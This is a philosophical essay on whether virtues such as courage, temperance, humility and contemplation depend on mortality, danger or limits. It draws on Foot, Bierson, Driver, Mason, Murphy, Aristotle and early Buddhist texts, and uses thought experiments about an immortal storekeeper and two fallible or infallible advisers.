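In her later book *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot sets out the life-form view, on which we judge a living thing by what members of its kind need to live well in their characteristic way. Bierson compares the judgement that a good human keeps her promises to the judgement that a good bobcat breeds in spring. Humans gain a great deal from being able to rely on each other's word, and Foot gives an example that involves death. Children depend on adults for many years, so it means a lot to parents to have a promise that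 someone will look after their children if the parents die. Rosalind Hursthouse, another philosopher in this tradition, argues that the virtues are a person's most reliable bet for a happy life, though they neither guarantee happiness nor are strictly necessary for it.

The life-form view readily explains how another kind of being could have other virtues. Bierson imagines highly evolved ants that never feel fear and never see their own good as separate from the colony's. He thinks courage would not be a virtue in them, but some excellence of cooperation might be. The two accounts can also differ about the same creature. Suppose the colony depends on guards that defend the entrance against wasps. On the corrective view, the guards need no virtue for this, because they are never tempted to run. On the life-form view, a guard that defends the entrance is a good ant of its kind, whether or not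 doing so is hard.

It is unclear how either account applies to a being that is the only one of its kind. Foot's corrective view concerns temptations that are common among humans, so an unusually fearless person can still have courage. The life-form view relies on what is characteristic of a species, and the immortal storekeeper has no species. One could appeal instead to its own weaknesses or to the role the villagers gave it, but a role is not a form of life, and a good storekeeper may just be one that suits the villagers.

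A virtue that answers a need also seems dispensable once the need is gone. Nussbaum considers Karl Marx's version of this objection, which is that virtues such as justice and generosity, as his contemporaries understood them, were responses to defective economic arrangements and that communism would leave them behind. She concedes that one can imagine human life without private property, and therefore without the virtues of managing it, but she doubts that people would so easily outgrow justice and courage. She says that removing one problem usually introduces another, and that every form of life has limits. Even an imagined god's life is limited, because it lacks the value of struggling against limits. This gives us good reason to expect that a transformed life would need some virtues, but not that it would need the ones on Aristotle's list.

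### Is virtue worth less to the safe?

Bierson thinks that whether virtue would be valuable in paradise is a more serious problem for Christians than whether people there could have it. He argues that the gods need not care that they would behave badly in dangers they will never meet. A defender of courage might answer that people in safe countries still need it, because cowardice also makes them guard their reputation, position and comfort too closely. Bierson accepts this but thinks it a weak defence of courage. Courage may still matter to a retired soldier, but less than it did on active service, and it would matter even less as paradise became more secure.

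Bierson makes a similar case for the other cardinal virtues. Temperance protects health, and it is less important where there is little to tempt anyone, which is why people advise eating before a trip to the supermarket. Mortality makes promises matter more, because a broken promise can be fatal and because a promise is one of the few ways to influence what happens after one's death. Nussbaum left prudence out of her argument, since immortals can obviously make better and worse choices. But Bierson suggests that prudence too would matter less if no mistake could cause suffering or death, just as voters care more about a president's judgement than about that of the child who rakes their leaves.

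He then rejects several ways out, of which these are the most important:

- Virtue might be a condition of entering paradise, with no further use inside. Bierson compares this to a billiards club that admits only people with very high IQs. The rule explains why applicants study for the test, but nothing explains the rule.
- Virtue might be good because it makes people resemble God, whether or not they need it. But great artists and scientists resemble God too, and nobody thinks that a person has to be a great artist to be good. To explain why courage is not optional in the same way, Bierson thinks one has to return to what a human life needs.
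- The resurrected might still be human, so that human virtues remain good for them. Bierson answers that what counts as excellence can change within one life. Sleeping in short stretches round the clock is good in a baby and not in an adult, and resurrection is at least as great a change as puberty.
- Earthly virtues might be approximations of others that people will need later. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler suggested that heaven has no room for patience but may need a temper that patience has formed. Bierson replies that the later virtue must be unlike patience, or it would be equally useless there, and yet enough like patience to explain why people should practise it now. Nobody can say what it is.

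These replies are strong, but the problem they leave comes more from safety than from deathlessness. Bierson's paradise has no pain or sorrow, and the retired soldier needs less courage because he is no longer in danger. If people lived for ever but could still lose a friend, a home or the use of their legs, courage would keep much of its value and might gain some. Bierson's argument about promises depends partly on death itself. Immortal parents would not need anyone to promise to raise their orphans, but a promise between immortals could bind them for much longer, and a victim of betrayal could remember it for ever.

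### Does limited time give choices their weight?

A further argument for the value of mortality concerns time rather than danger. Nussbaum wrote in 1994 that the intensity with which people pursue many activities makes sense only because they know their opportunities are finite. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler developed a similar idea in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), arguing that people value things, and rank some above others, against the background of limited time. The British philosopher Bernard Williams had given a different reason in a 1973 essay on Karel Čapek's play *The Makropulos Case*, whose heroine has been forty-two for three hundred years. She has grown cold and indifferent, and refuses to take the elixir that would keep her alive. Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would run out of the desires that give a person a reason to go on living, which he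 called categorical desires.

Fischer answers Nussbaum's version with an example from his own profession. Getting a paper into a leading philosophy journal would still mean something to someone who had forever to try. It would still be difficult, perhaps more so with so many more philosophers competing. Authors could face indefinitely many rejections, and they might set new goals, such as publishing regularly. Fischer imagines the humiliation of a philosopher who has lived for a very long time and published only one paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

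The example shows that success can matter when time is unlimited, if success is hard and failure hurts. It is less effective against Scheffler's point about choice, since an immortal who picks the wrong career can try every other one later. But some opportunities come only once, even for an immortal. Someone who skips a friend's wedding to finish a paper cannot attend it in the next century, and if the friend is mortal, there may be little time to make up for missing it.

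Anderson takes a position between Williams and Fischer. He thinks a very long life will probably become boring at some point, but that a person can recover as long as the life is finite, because the sense that time is running out can revive lost desires. He therefore thinks a life that cannot end would be very bad, but sees nothing bad in one that lasts a hundred million years. However, the sense that time is running out is weakest in very long lives, where his argument needs it most. A person with ninety million years left would hardly feel short of time and would need some other source of new desires, which an immortal might have as well.

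If any of these arguments succeeds, it shows that limited time makes choices weighty or keeps desires alive, but linking either effect to virtue requires a further step. A person who cared about nothing could hardly be courageous or just, so if Williams is right, anyone who became as indifferent as his heroine would risk losing these virtues. On Scheffler's argument, people with unlimited time would risk losing them only if they stopped caring about each other, and Fischer's examples of love, loneliness and failed marriages make that hard to believe.

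### Virtues for good conditions

Bierson's own solution, that people need virtues to enjoy perfect conditions, depends on looking at how virtues shape what people enjoy rather than what they do. A generous friend is glad to hear of one's promotion, while an envious friend is bitter about it. As the world gets better, the generous person has more to enjoy and the envious person has more to resent. Philosophers who look only at actions naturally conclude that virtue has little value where nothing is wrong, because good actions make the most difference where something is wrong.

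He supports this with what he calls the dilemma of the vicious. In paradise everything is as it should be, but vicious people want it to be otherwise. If they cannot change it, they are dissatisfied forever, and if they can change part of it, they cut themselves off from the good that everyone else shares. His main example is a racist in heaven, who wants to be above people of other races as well as happy, and so would experience perfect equality as an insult.

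The same reasoning applies to traits close to humility and non-acquisitiveness. Bierson contrasts an adoring fan, who is delighted to be near someone she admires, with a resentful critic who keeps insisting she is just as good. Only the fan can enjoy a place where many people are better than she is. Liberality, which he takes from Aquinas, is the virtue of valuing possessions according to one's need. Greedy people think of themselves as owners, so they get no joy from seeing others finally receive what they lacked. Extravagant givers think of themselves as benefactors and are unhappy when nobody needs their help.

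Temperance matters because indulgence tends to make people harder to please. A grumbling diner gets no pleasure from an ordinary meal and finds an exquisite one merely passable, and no supply of new dishes could keep such a diner satisfied for eternity. This also partly answers Williams, because it suggests that some boredom comes from the bored person's character and not from the length of their life.

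Good taste seems to raise a problem, since a person without it also enjoys paradise less. Bierson replies that a vice spoils other enjoyments, while a lack of taste usually does not. Someone with no taste in architecture misses only one pleasure in a cathedral, but an impatient visitor finds the whole service unpleasant and cannot enjoy the building either.

His account of courage is the least convincing part for readers who do not share his faith. He argues that the blessed need courage to enjoy the presence of God, who is good but unpredictable, much as a child may trust her parents and still fear what will happen at the doctor's. Without a being like this in paradise, or some other reason for fear, there would again be no need for courage. The arguments about envy, greed and temperance do not depend on such a premise.

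Suppose the storekeeper takes pleasure in being needed. After a century of good harvests, the barns are full and the villagers have learned to keep excellent accounts themselves. If the storekeeper is vain, the village's success will make it miserable, but if it is humble, it can share in that success. It still cannot starve or die, so humility would be valuable to it for a reason unrelated to hunger or death. That reason applies only if the storekeeper can enjoy things or be dissatisfied with them.

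On Bierson's account, a storekeeper that felt neither pleasure nor dissatisfaction would gain nothing from virtue and lose nothing through vice. It would have no stakes, meaning that things could not go well or badly for it. The villagers would still have good reason to want it to share out the grain fairly, but that reason would rest on what it does and on their own need for food.

Bierson's account of fearlessness suggests that a storekeeper that was content with everything would not have every virtue he describes, though it might appear to, because it would enjoy perfect conditions without any trouble. He thinks fearless people can stand before God without distress only because they do not grasp what they are standing before, so their enjoyment is shallow. Similarly, if a storekeeper would be just as content in a famine, its enjoyment of full barns does not come from the villagers having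 enough to eat.

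## Which kinds of humility require limits, and which limits?

When the villagers praise the storekeeper's accounts, it replies that the farmers did the hard part. Philosophers disagree about what would make this reply humble. Some say the storekeeper has to think less of its work than the work deserves. Others say it has to face its own mistakes, care little about its standing, or regard the farmers as its moral equals. A being that lacks some human limit may therefore be capable of humility on one view but not on another.

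### Underestimating oneself

The American philosopher Julia Driver revived the subject in 1989 by claiming that modest people are ignorant of how good they are and underestimate themselves to some extent, whatever the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this does not require a low opinion of oneself. The best pianist in a country is modest by Driver's standard if she sincerely believes she is about the tenth best, even though she still thinks very well of her playing. Driver's account explains why "I am modest" sounds like a joke, since modest people would underrate their modesty along with their other good qualities. Driver thinks humble people, unlike modest ones, can judge themselves accurately, but many philosophers treat the two traits as one.

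Hughes (2023), in *Humility's Independence*, objects with the example of Bruno, a runner who underestimates himself before a race and then comes third. He realises that he is better than he thought, but when people congratulate him, he says that he was surprised and still has a long way to go before he can win. He has lost a false belief but seems as modest as before. Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015), in *Intellectual Humility*, add that underestimating oneself is not enough for humility. A man can underrate his talents and still be unaware of his weaknesses, or turn hostile whenever someone mentions them.

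If Driver is right, a modest being must be ignorant of some of its own merits. A being that knew everything about itself could not be modest, even if it were mortal. An immortal being could be modest forever if it kept underestimating itself, even if it were right about everything else.

Philippa Foot and Michael Slote thought humility corrects a general human tendency to think too highly of oneself, which fits the corrective view of virtue that Foot held in the 1970s. On this view, a person may need to aim for a low estimate of herself to reach an accurate one, as a builder who always finishes late might add two weeks to her first estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Foot and Slote offer no evidence for the tendency, which may vary with culture, skill and temperament.

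Whitcomb and colleagues describe a student who already underestimates herself. She hardly speaks in class because she wrongly believes that she doesn't understand the material, and when her group does well she credits the others. Correcting her self-assessment downward would make it even less accurate.

On the corrective account, humility is useful because it corrects a bias in one's own favour, and a being can have other limits without having that bias. For example, an adviser who was often wrong but knew exactly how often would have nothing to correct. An immortal who overestimated himself would need humility as much as anyone, and without it he could do harm for longer.

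### Owning one's limitations

Whitcomb and colleagues define intellectual humility as being properly attentive to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. Being attentive means that a limitation comes to mind when the situation calls for it, rather than constantly. Owning a limitation involves believing that one has it and that its bad results are due to it, admitting it to others, caring about it, and regretting it without becoming hostile.

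One of their examples is a university administrator who knows that he is terrible at budgets but does not own this limitation. He overspends drastically and then blames his staff or the recession. The paper opens with a contrasting example, a well-read woman called Mary. When someone mentions an author as if everybody knew him, she says that she has never heard of him.

The limitations they list are gaps in knowledge, mistakes, unreliable faculties such as a bad memory, skills one has not learned, and flaws of intellectual character. Death is not on the list, and a being could have all of these limitations for ever. Ageing matters a little, because it affects which response to a limitation is appropriate. They suggest that a young person should perhaps try to overcome a limitation that someone old and feeble would do better to accept. An immortal who never grew feeble would seldom have that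 reason to accept a limitation. It would have time to learn to do budgets, for example, so owning its limitations might demand more of it than of a human.

The hardest case for this account is a man who admits every weakness but constantly brags about his strengths. He seems to count as humble, since the definition concerns only limitations. Whitcomb and colleagues reply that a fully coherent person could not be like this. Someone whose memory is better than 95 per cent of people's has a limitation, because about 5 per cent have better memories. If she takes proper account of the 5 per cent, consistency requires her to do the same for the 95 per cent, which rules out arrogance about her memory. They accept that most people are not fully coherent and can be humble and arrogant at once.

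The reply is convincing about beliefs but less so about feelings. A man can accept both figures calmly and still talk about the larger one all through dinner. They would answer that coherence covers feelings as well, but it is hard to see what is inconsistent about greatly enjoying his rank and also greatly regretting that it is not higher.

They also distinguish the trait from the virtue. A greedy manager whose company values humility might train himself to notice and admit his limitations, because good ratings from his staff will get him promoted. On their account he does become intellectually humble, but his humility is not an intellectual virtue, because he does not want truth or understanding. So to have the virtue, a being must have limitations and also care about the truth.

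A being with no limitations would have none to own, but it might still be disposed to own limitations if it would have admitted its mistakes had it made any. Bierson applied the same test to courage, and it has the same weakness for a being that is perfect by nature, since it is unclear what an all-knowing being would be like if it made mistakes.

### Caring little about status

For Robert Roberts and Jay Wood, humility is a matter of what people care about. They describe it as the opposite of fourteen vices, including vanity, arrogance, snobbery and domination, and think the first two give a close idea of what it is. Vain people care too much about being well regarded, because of the importance it gives them. Arrogant people infer from their superiority that they are entitled to things they are not. A humble scholar cares unusually little about the importance that vain people seek, often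 because she is so interested in her subject.

Whitcomb and colleagues test this account with Professor P, an extremely talented philosopher who knows he is talented. He loves knowledge so much that he never thinks about status, and he doesn't try to impress anyone or expect special treatment. But when someone points out a mistake, he tries to justify it, cover it up or explain it away. Whitcomb and colleagues conclude that he lacks humility despite his low concern for status. They also describe a woman who owns her limitations but cares about status, because her male-dominated profession sidelines people without it and her family depends on her income.

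Professor P is odd, since people usually cover up mistakes to protect their standing. A defender of Roberts and Wood could say that he does care about status, if only his standing in his own eyes. That defence works only if no other motive could explain his behaviour, but attachment to a theory might. A man who has spent thirty years on an argument may be unable to bear the thought that it is wrong, even if nobody else would ever find out.

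The woman is less of a problem for a more careful version of the account in *Humility and Ethical Development* (Mason, 2020), which argues that humble people do not value being better than others for its own sake. They may still want a high position because it pays the rent. For Mason, to be humble about running, a person must care about running and not value being better at it than others. Her example is Anna, who may be disappointed to come last because it suggests that she could have run better, but not because others beat her.

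Mason contrasts Anna with Gwendolen, the heroine of George Eliot's *Daniel Deronda*. Gwendolen is proud of her singing until a musician she respects tells her that she has no special talent, and after that she can't enjoy music. She now sees her limits accurately, but she is no humbler. This counts against any account on which knowing one's limits is enough for humility, though Whitcomb and colleagues could say that she knows her limits without owning them.

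Competitive games are a harder case for Mason, because nobody can play chess well without trying to beat the other player. She answers that a humble player wants to win because winning is part of playing well, and takes no satisfaction in being above the loser. This is plausible for friendly games, but professionals whose careers depend on their ranking may find it difficult to tell the two motives apart, even in themselves.

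Neither version requires a humble being to lack anything except a certain desire, so it could be all-knowing, all-powerful and immortal. It would need rivals or peers, though, to have an occasion to show that it doesn't care about outdoing them. Mason's condition about caring also excludes some beings that have no interest in status. If the storekeeper doesn't care about keeping good accounts, its indifference to having the best accounts in the district doesn't show that it is humble.

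### Equal worth and directed attention

For Aaron Ben-Ze'ev, modesty is knowing that everyone has equal moral worth regardless of talent. The best surgeon in a hospital is modest in this sense if she knows both that she is the best and that her life matters no more than the porter's. This kind of modesty requires accurate beliefs, so more knowledge helps, whereas on Driver's account more knowledge makes modesty harder.

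Hughes makes two objections to accounts of this kind. A person can talk down to a colleague, and so fail to respect him, without making any immodest claim about herself. And a person who treats everyone else as her superior also fails to see people as equals, but it would be odd to call her immodest. One could add that a cook may sincerely believe in human equality and still boast about his cooking.

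In Ben-Ze'ev's sense of modesty, a modest being must have moral equals, but it does not have to be ignorant or weak. An infallible immortal could be modest if it had the same moral worth as everyone else. Traditional Christianity holds that God is worth more than his creatures, so its God could not be modest in this sense.

Bommarito's account fits the storekeeper's reply best. He argues that modest people have good qualities and often know it, but tend not to dwell on them. When they do think about a success, they focus on the teachers, parents or good luck that helped bring it about. This pattern of attention must also come from good values, so someone who avoids thinking about her talents only because they remind her of a hated father does not count as modest.

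Mason thinks the attention is a symptom of humility rather than humility itself. She imagines someone who listens closely to skilful poetry readings so that she can tell a friend about them. This person attends to other people's merits out of a good concern, but that makes her a good friend rather than a humble person. Mason also points out that people show humility about failures as well as successes, for example by apologising, whereas Bommarito's account requires a good quality to be modest about.

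His account may require limited attention, which nobody else mentions. While a person is thinking about her teachers, she isn't thinking about her prize. A mind that attended fully to everything at once could not turn away from its own merits, although it might still give them no more weight than they deserved. The account may also require having depended on others or on luck, because a being that had always existed and owed nothing to anyone would have no teachers or good luck to think about. The God of classical theology meets neither condition, but the immortal storekeeper easily meets both, since it depends on whoever grew the grain it counts.

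### Humility and servility

The shy student and the hostile man both underrate their abilities, but neither is a model of humility. Whitcomb and colleagues explain this by defining humility as the right stance toward one's limitations and proper pride as the right stance toward one's strengths. People are servile if they make too much of their limitations or too little of their strengths, and arrogant if they do the opposite. So the student can develop the proper pride she needs without becoming less humble.

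Thomas Aquinas wrote in *Humility*, a question of his *Summa Theologiae*, that humility restrains people from reaching for things beyond them, while magnanimity pushes them toward great things that are within reason. The two virtues therefore do not conflict. He thought it bad for a man to lower himself by failing to understand his own dignity and comparing himself to senseless beasts. He also repeated Augustine's remark that humility put on for show is great pride.

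Uriah Heep, the clerk in Charles Dickens's *David Copperfield*, shows why people fake humility. He tells everyone how humble he is while he works to gain power over them. As Mason recounts, he learned the method from his father, who told him, "People like to be above you". A poor boy who depends on the goodwill of richer people has good reason to act as if he were beneath them. Need and dependence can therefore produce servility, or a show of humility, without producing the virtue. The storekeeper needs little from the villagers, so it has less reason than Uriah to flatter them, which makes its reply to their praise better evidence of what it thinks.

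Critics have long suspected that praise of humility serves the powerful. Jackson (2020), in *A humble God?*, recounts the theologian Valerie Saiving Goldstein's objection to Reinhold Niebuhr, who treated pride as the main human sin and humility as the cure. She thought his view might be a good message for men in power but did not at all describe women who were struggling to develop their abilities.

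The objection is strong against accounts that require everyone to think less of themselves. It is weaker against Mason's, because she thinks people must care about rank to accept an inferior place, and humble people don't care about it. But people can accept an inferior place without caring about rank. A servant may bow to his master because he is afraid of losing his job, and have no view about whether masters are better than servants. Whitcomb and colleagues can describe him more accurately, because he may own his limitations properly and still have no chance to act on his strengths.

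### Dependence and finitude

None of these accounts makes death a condition of humility. The best case that it is one comes from philosophers who think humility concerns human nature as well as individual weaknesses.

Nancy Snow (1995) defined humility as a disposition to let awareness of one's limitations, and concern about them, realistically influence how one thinks and acts. She also described an existential humility, which responds to the limits of the human condition rather than to one person's shortcomings. Jeanine Grenberg, in *Kant and the Ethics of Humility* (2005), argued that humility is the right perspective on oneself as a rational agent who is dependent and corrupt, but also capable and dignified.

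A surgeon might freely admit that she is bad at budgets, slow at languages and weaker than a colleague at one operation. But she might never have reflected that she would know nothing without her teachers, that she was helpless for years as a child and will probably be helpless again, or that the hospital will manage well after she dies. She acknowledges her particular limitations, yet she seems to have missed the most important facts about herself. If recognizing those facts is the deepest kind of humility, a being that depended on nobody and would never die could not have it, because the facts would not be true of it.

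The argument supports a link between humility and dependence better than one between humility and death. For Kant, the most important limit was moral. Hughes, discussing Robin Dillon's reading of Kant, reports that Kant thought all humility based on comparing oneself with other people was false, because the comparison turns into a competition. True humility, on this view, comes from comparing oneself honestly with the moral law. Falling short of that law does not depend on being mortal, since people who lived for ever could still do so, and someone with a holy will would not, even with only a day to live.

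Aquinas held that humility is mainly submission to God, and that it is fitting for every human being because even the best person is imperfect compared with God. *The Virtue of Humility*, a study of his view, adds that he thought humility necessary for prayer because a humble man recognises that he is needy. But angels are also imperfect compared with God and depend on him for their existence, and they do not die. The blessed dead, who will not die again, would still be creatures. By Aquinas's reasoning, then, humility requires being a creature, whether or not that creature can die.

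Snow's existential humility gives death a stronger role, since death is one of the limits of the human condition. If someone defined a kind of humility as the honest acceptance that one will die, only mortals could have it, just as only those who do not yet see God can have faith as Aquinas defines it. But an immortal could still be humble in other ways, just as people with perfect eyesight can be humble about things other than being short-sighted. The immortal storekeeper could accept that others made it, that it relies on farmers for something to count, and that the village existed before it did.

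### Could a being without limits be humble?

God is the hardest test, because he is supposed to have no ignorance, weakness, dependence or equals. Christians have a particular reason to ask about his humility, because Paul says in his letter to the Philippians that Christ humbled himself by becoming human and accepting death.

Aquinas considered the objection that humility cannot be a virtue, since virtue belongs to what is perfect, and God, who is perfect, cannot submit to anything. He answered that God is humble only in the human nature he took on. The Biola University Center for Christian Thought describes a related difficulty. If humble people rank themselves below others in skill or worth, God can't be humble, because he is the standard for the ranking. Matthew Wilcoxen, whose book Jackson reviews, defends the view that God is humble in his divine nature, which has been a minority position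 among theologians. He takes from Augustine the idea that humility is primarily a superior lowering himself, rather than an inferior being servile.

Murphy (2023), in *Précis of Divine Holiness and Divine Action*, defines humility in a way that a being without limits could satisfy. Following Roberts and Wood, he thinks a humble being tends not to appeal to reasons based on its own rank when it considers pursuing some other good. He rejects definitions such as Snow's for this purpose because they involve recognising one's own weaknesses, and God has none.

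Murphy believes that God's perfection gives God real reasons to keep his distance from anything imperfect, so he could reasonably have created nothing, or created a world and stayed hidden from it. Instead, out of love, God set those reasons aside and created the world, revealed himself and became human. Murphy thinks the reasons that humans take their own status to give them are often not good reasons, so humility requires people to see through them.

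On this account, higher status allows greater humility. A duke who helps push a stranger's car out of the mud has more status to set aside than a farmhand who does the same, and God has more to set aside than the duke.

A follower of Aquinas could reply that Murphy is using the word "humility" for something else. For Aquinas, humility restrains a desire for what is beyond one's powers, and knowledge of one's own defects guides it. Nothing is beyond God's powers, and he has no defects. The duke may have the same opinion of himself as an arrogant duke who drives past, and his conduct on the muddy road could be kindness or good manners instead of humility.

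The objection is partly right. Professor P never invokes his status either, and he is not humble, so Murphy's definition leaves something out for beings that make mistakes. The surgeon who refers a patient to a better colleague also needs more than indifference to rank, because she has to know that the colleague is better. But part of what she does is what Murphy describes, since she gives no weight against the patient's good to the thought that surgeons of her standing keep their own patients. A being that made no mistakes would have nothing to cover up, so for such a being this part might be the whole of humility. People can also recognise this shared part in ordinary life, which makes the extension easier to accept than Augustine's proposal about courage in heaven.

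Yadav (2023), in *All Shall Love Me and Despair! Murphy on Divine Holiness*, objects to Murphy's application of the definition to God. Murphy holds that God's love for creatures is a free choice, and that God would have been equally perfect had he chosen otherwise. Yadav replies that such acts reveal nothing about God's character. If a nobleman drops some coins from his carriage, but releasing poisonous snakes would have been just as compatible with his character, the villagers should be glad of the coins but have no reason to be grateful to him. This is a serious problem if humility is a virtue, because a virtue is a lasting disposition rather than a single good choice.

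Yadav also doubts that superior status gives God a reason to stay away. Murphy's examples involve activities meant for rough equals, as when a professional tennis player faces a novice in a championship match. But the professional can properly give the novice a lesson, just as a parent can show a child how to tie a shoe. It would be more awkward for Yadav to teach his wife to tie hers, since she is as good at it as he is. If God relates to creatures as a teacher relates to pupils, his status gives him no reason for distance to set aside, so by Murphy's definition coming close to them is not especially humble.

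Both criticisms concern Murphy's theology more than his definition. A being without limits could have a settled character and could sometimes have real claims of status that it regularly declined to press. It would then be humble in Murphy's sense, though not in the senses given by Driver, Snow, or Whitcomb and colleagues.

### Two advisers

Suppose a hospital employs two advisers to tell doctors which drugs are safe to combine. Vera is mortal and never gives a wrong answer, while Otto is immortal and gets 5 answers in 100 wrong. Both care about their work. If humility depended on mortality, Vera should be better placed to be humble than Otto.

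| Humility understood as | Vera, who never errs but will die | Otto, who errs on 5 answers in 100 but never dies |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimating oneself | Possible only if she is wrong about herself | Possible |
| Correcting self-flattery | No use for it if she judges herself correctly | Useful if he thinks he errs less often than he does |
| Owning limitations | Possible for things she doesn't know or can't do | Possible for these and for wrong answers |
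| Low concern for status | Possible | Possible |
| Recognising equal moral worth | Possible | Possible |
| Directing attention away from one's merits | Possible | Possible |
| Accepting dependence and finitude | Possible | Possible, except for his own death |

To be modest about her accuracy in Driver's sense, Vera must falsely believe that she sometimes gives wrong answers. If a doctor asks how often she does, her sincere answer will be her first wrong one, so she can be modest about her accuracy only as long as nobody asks about it.

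She can own her limitations more easily, because someone who is never wrong may still not know everything. When a new drug arrives that nobody has studied, she can say she doesn't know, as Mary did about the unfamiliar author. If she could answer every question about drugs, she would have to own limitations in something else, perhaps her singing.

How Otto should own his limitation depends on how well he can tell which of his answers are wrong. If they all feel equally certain to him, he should be 95 per cent confident in each and suggest a second check whenever a mistake could kill someone. But if he notices that 20 answers in every 100 feel doubtful, and that all five mistakes fall among them, he can be sure of the other 80. He should be only 75 per cent confident in the doubtful ones, since 15 of those 20 are right. He would make too little of his limitation if he never expressed doubt,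 and too much of it if he apologised equally for all 100 answers, in which case the doctors would soon stop listening to his warnings.

Otto still faces all of this even though he lives for ever. At 100 answers a day he makes 1,825 mistakes a year, so after a thousand years he will have made more than 1.8 million, far more than any mortal adviser could admit in a lifetime.

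## Does contemplation need a mortal body?

On Aristotle's account, living forever would mostly give someone who wanted to contemplate more time to do it, whereas it gives Otto more mistakes to admit. Aristotle's gods contemplate and never die, and what he says about human beings suggests that their bodies mostly hinder contemplation.

### Aristotle and Plotinus on the body

Aristotle ranks contemplation first partly because it is the most self-sufficient activity. He argues that a generous person needs money to give away, a brave person needs power, and a temperate person needs opportunities for indulgence. Someone contemplating the truth needs none of these, and Aristotle adds that they may even be hindrances. For example, the owner of a large estate has to spend time managing it that he would rather spend contemplating.

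Aristotle also says that people can contemplate more continuously than they can perform any action. But he concedes that human nature is not self-sufficient for contemplation, because the body needs health, food and other care. A philosopher also lives among other people and will choose to treat them well, so he needs the means to do so, though moderate means are enough. Aristotle adds that contemplation makes a human life completely happy only if the life is long enough.

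In these chapters, hunger, illness and early death only detract from contemplation. Aristotle rejects the advice that mortals should think mortal thoughts, and says we must, as far as we can, "make ourselves immortal" by living according to reason. The storekeeper seems well placed to do this, since it needs only lamp oil. Its main obstacle is its job, because keeping accounts always serves some further purpose.

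On Aristotle's account, contemplation does not require ignorance. Someone who knew everything would have nothing left to find out but could still contemplate, because contemplation includes dwelling on a truth one already has, as the retired engineer does with her old proof. Aristotle expects people who know to spend their time more pleasantly than people who are still inquiring.

Plotinus thought even less of the body. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he described wisdom as an intellectual activity that turns away from lower things and leads the soul upward. His wise man gives his body what it needs, but pain and misfortune do not affect his happiness. Aristotle is probably right about health, though, since a migraine makes it hard to follow a proof.

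Plotinus's view nonetheless suggests an argument that the virtue of contemplation needs a body. If contemplative wisdom consists in turning away from the body, only a soul with a body could have it. The activity of contemplation would not need one, since Plotinus thought the divine Intellect, which has no virtues, knows the truth perfectly. On the corrective view, too, a being that could never be distracted would lack the virtue, because it would have no distraction to overcome. But if the trait is a lasting readiness to attend to the truth, such a being could have it more fully than any human.

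### Death as a method

Some religious traditions use the thought of death, which Aristotle wanted people to rise above. The Rule of Benedict, a sixth-century guide to monastic life, tells monks to keep death before their eyes every day. This instruction comes between one to long for eternal life and one to keep watch over one's actions, so it seems meant to make monks careful about how they live.

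Early Buddhist texts describe such a practice in more detail. In *Mindfulness of Death (1)*, the Buddha asks some monks how they keep death in mind. One thinks about how much he could accomplish if he lived for another day and night and attended to the teaching. Others imagine living for only a day, or for the time it takes to eat a meal, four mouthfuls or one mouthful, or to take a single breath. The Buddha approves only of the last two and calls the others heedless. A monk who imagines having until tomorrow can still put off practising until this evening.

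*Mindfulness of Death (2)* describes a monk who considers at nightfall how he might die before morning, for instance from a snakebite, a fall or a bad meal. He then asks whether he has any bad qualities that would obstruct him if he died that night. If so, he works to get rid of them as urgently as a man would put out a fire in his turban. If not, he can be joyful and continue his training. He repeats this at dawn.

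These practices could support three different claims about death:

- **Death motivates contemplation.** Both discourses support this, since the monks practise harder because they may have little time left.
- **Death is an object of contemplation.** The second discourse supports this to some extent, but the monk soon turns from the snake to his own character. Other early texts stay with death for longer, and have monks picture a corpse as it decays and reflect that their own bodies will do the same.
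- **Death is a condition of contemplation.** Neither discourse supports this. Both say that the practice leads to "the deathless", a Buddhist term for liberation from birth and death. A monk may need the thought of death to get there, but that is a claim about how he acquires a state of mind, not about who could have it.

An immortal could contemplate the deaths of others, but it could not truthfully think that it might die tonight. Only mortals can practice that exercise, just as only mortals can humbly accept that they will die.

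It is also doubtful whether the exercise is contemplation in Aristotle's sense. The monk thinks about death in order to abandon bad qualities, whereas Aristotle's philosopher contemplates for its own sake. Recollecting death may be closer to preparation for contemplation. The discourses teach the method but are not evidence that it works, and psychologists would have to test that with experiments on reminders of death.

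### The long-lived gods

If people practise because death may be near, beings whose deaths are far away should have less reason to practise. The gods of Buddhist tradition live for immense periods before they die and are reborn. A discourse in dhamma.gift's *Aṅguttara Nikāya*, a translation of one of the main collections of the Buddha's teachings, lists birth among certain long-lived gods as one of eight situations that are wrong for living the spiritual life.

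A common explanation is that these gods are too comfortable. *The Perfect Human Rebirth*, a modern Tibetan Buddhist teaching from the Lama Yeshe Wisdom Archive, describes some gods as distracted by pleasure and others as absorbed in concentration. Both groups find it very hard to see the nature of suffering, so they have little reason to look for a way out of it.

The early discourse does not give this explanation. A traditional commentary takes the discourse to refer to gods who have no perception at all. The translator adds that it also seems to apply to gods without bodies, who cannot hear anyone teach. On this reading, a body matters to spiritual practice because it makes hearing the teaching possible, rather than because it is mortal.

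The rest of the list also makes it hard to believe that hardship is what helps. It includes people reborn in hell, as animals or as afflicted spirits, who have the most to escape from. It also includes people who live where no monks or nuns travel, hold false views, lack the intelligence to understand the teaching, or live when no Buddha has taught. Most of them lack access to the teaching or the ability to use it. The discourse also calls the Buddha a teacher of gods and humans, which suggests that at least some gods can learn.

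Another discourse in dhamma.gift's *Aṅguttara Nikāya* compares the gods with two groups of humans, ordinary people and the people of Uttarakuru, a land to the north. The gods have the longest lives, the most beauty and the most happiness, while the people of Uttarakuru have exceptional living conditions and a fixed lifespan. Ordinary people surpass both in heroism and mindfulness, and can live the spiritual life. Since the people of Uttarakuru die too, mortality alone cannot explain the difference. The discourse does not explain it, but the monk's routine suggests that not knowing when one will die may help. Someone who knew exactly when she would die could not persuade herself to practise tonight by thinking that a snake might kill her.

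The gods absorbed in concentration resemble Aristotle's gods. Aristotle thought undisturbed contemplation was the best life, while the Tibetan teaching treats these gods' absorption as an obstacle, because it keeps them from seeing suffering and they will fall into a worse rebirth when it ends. The two views differ on what is most worth attending to, but neither requires a being to be mortal to attend to it.

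### Claude in conversation with itself

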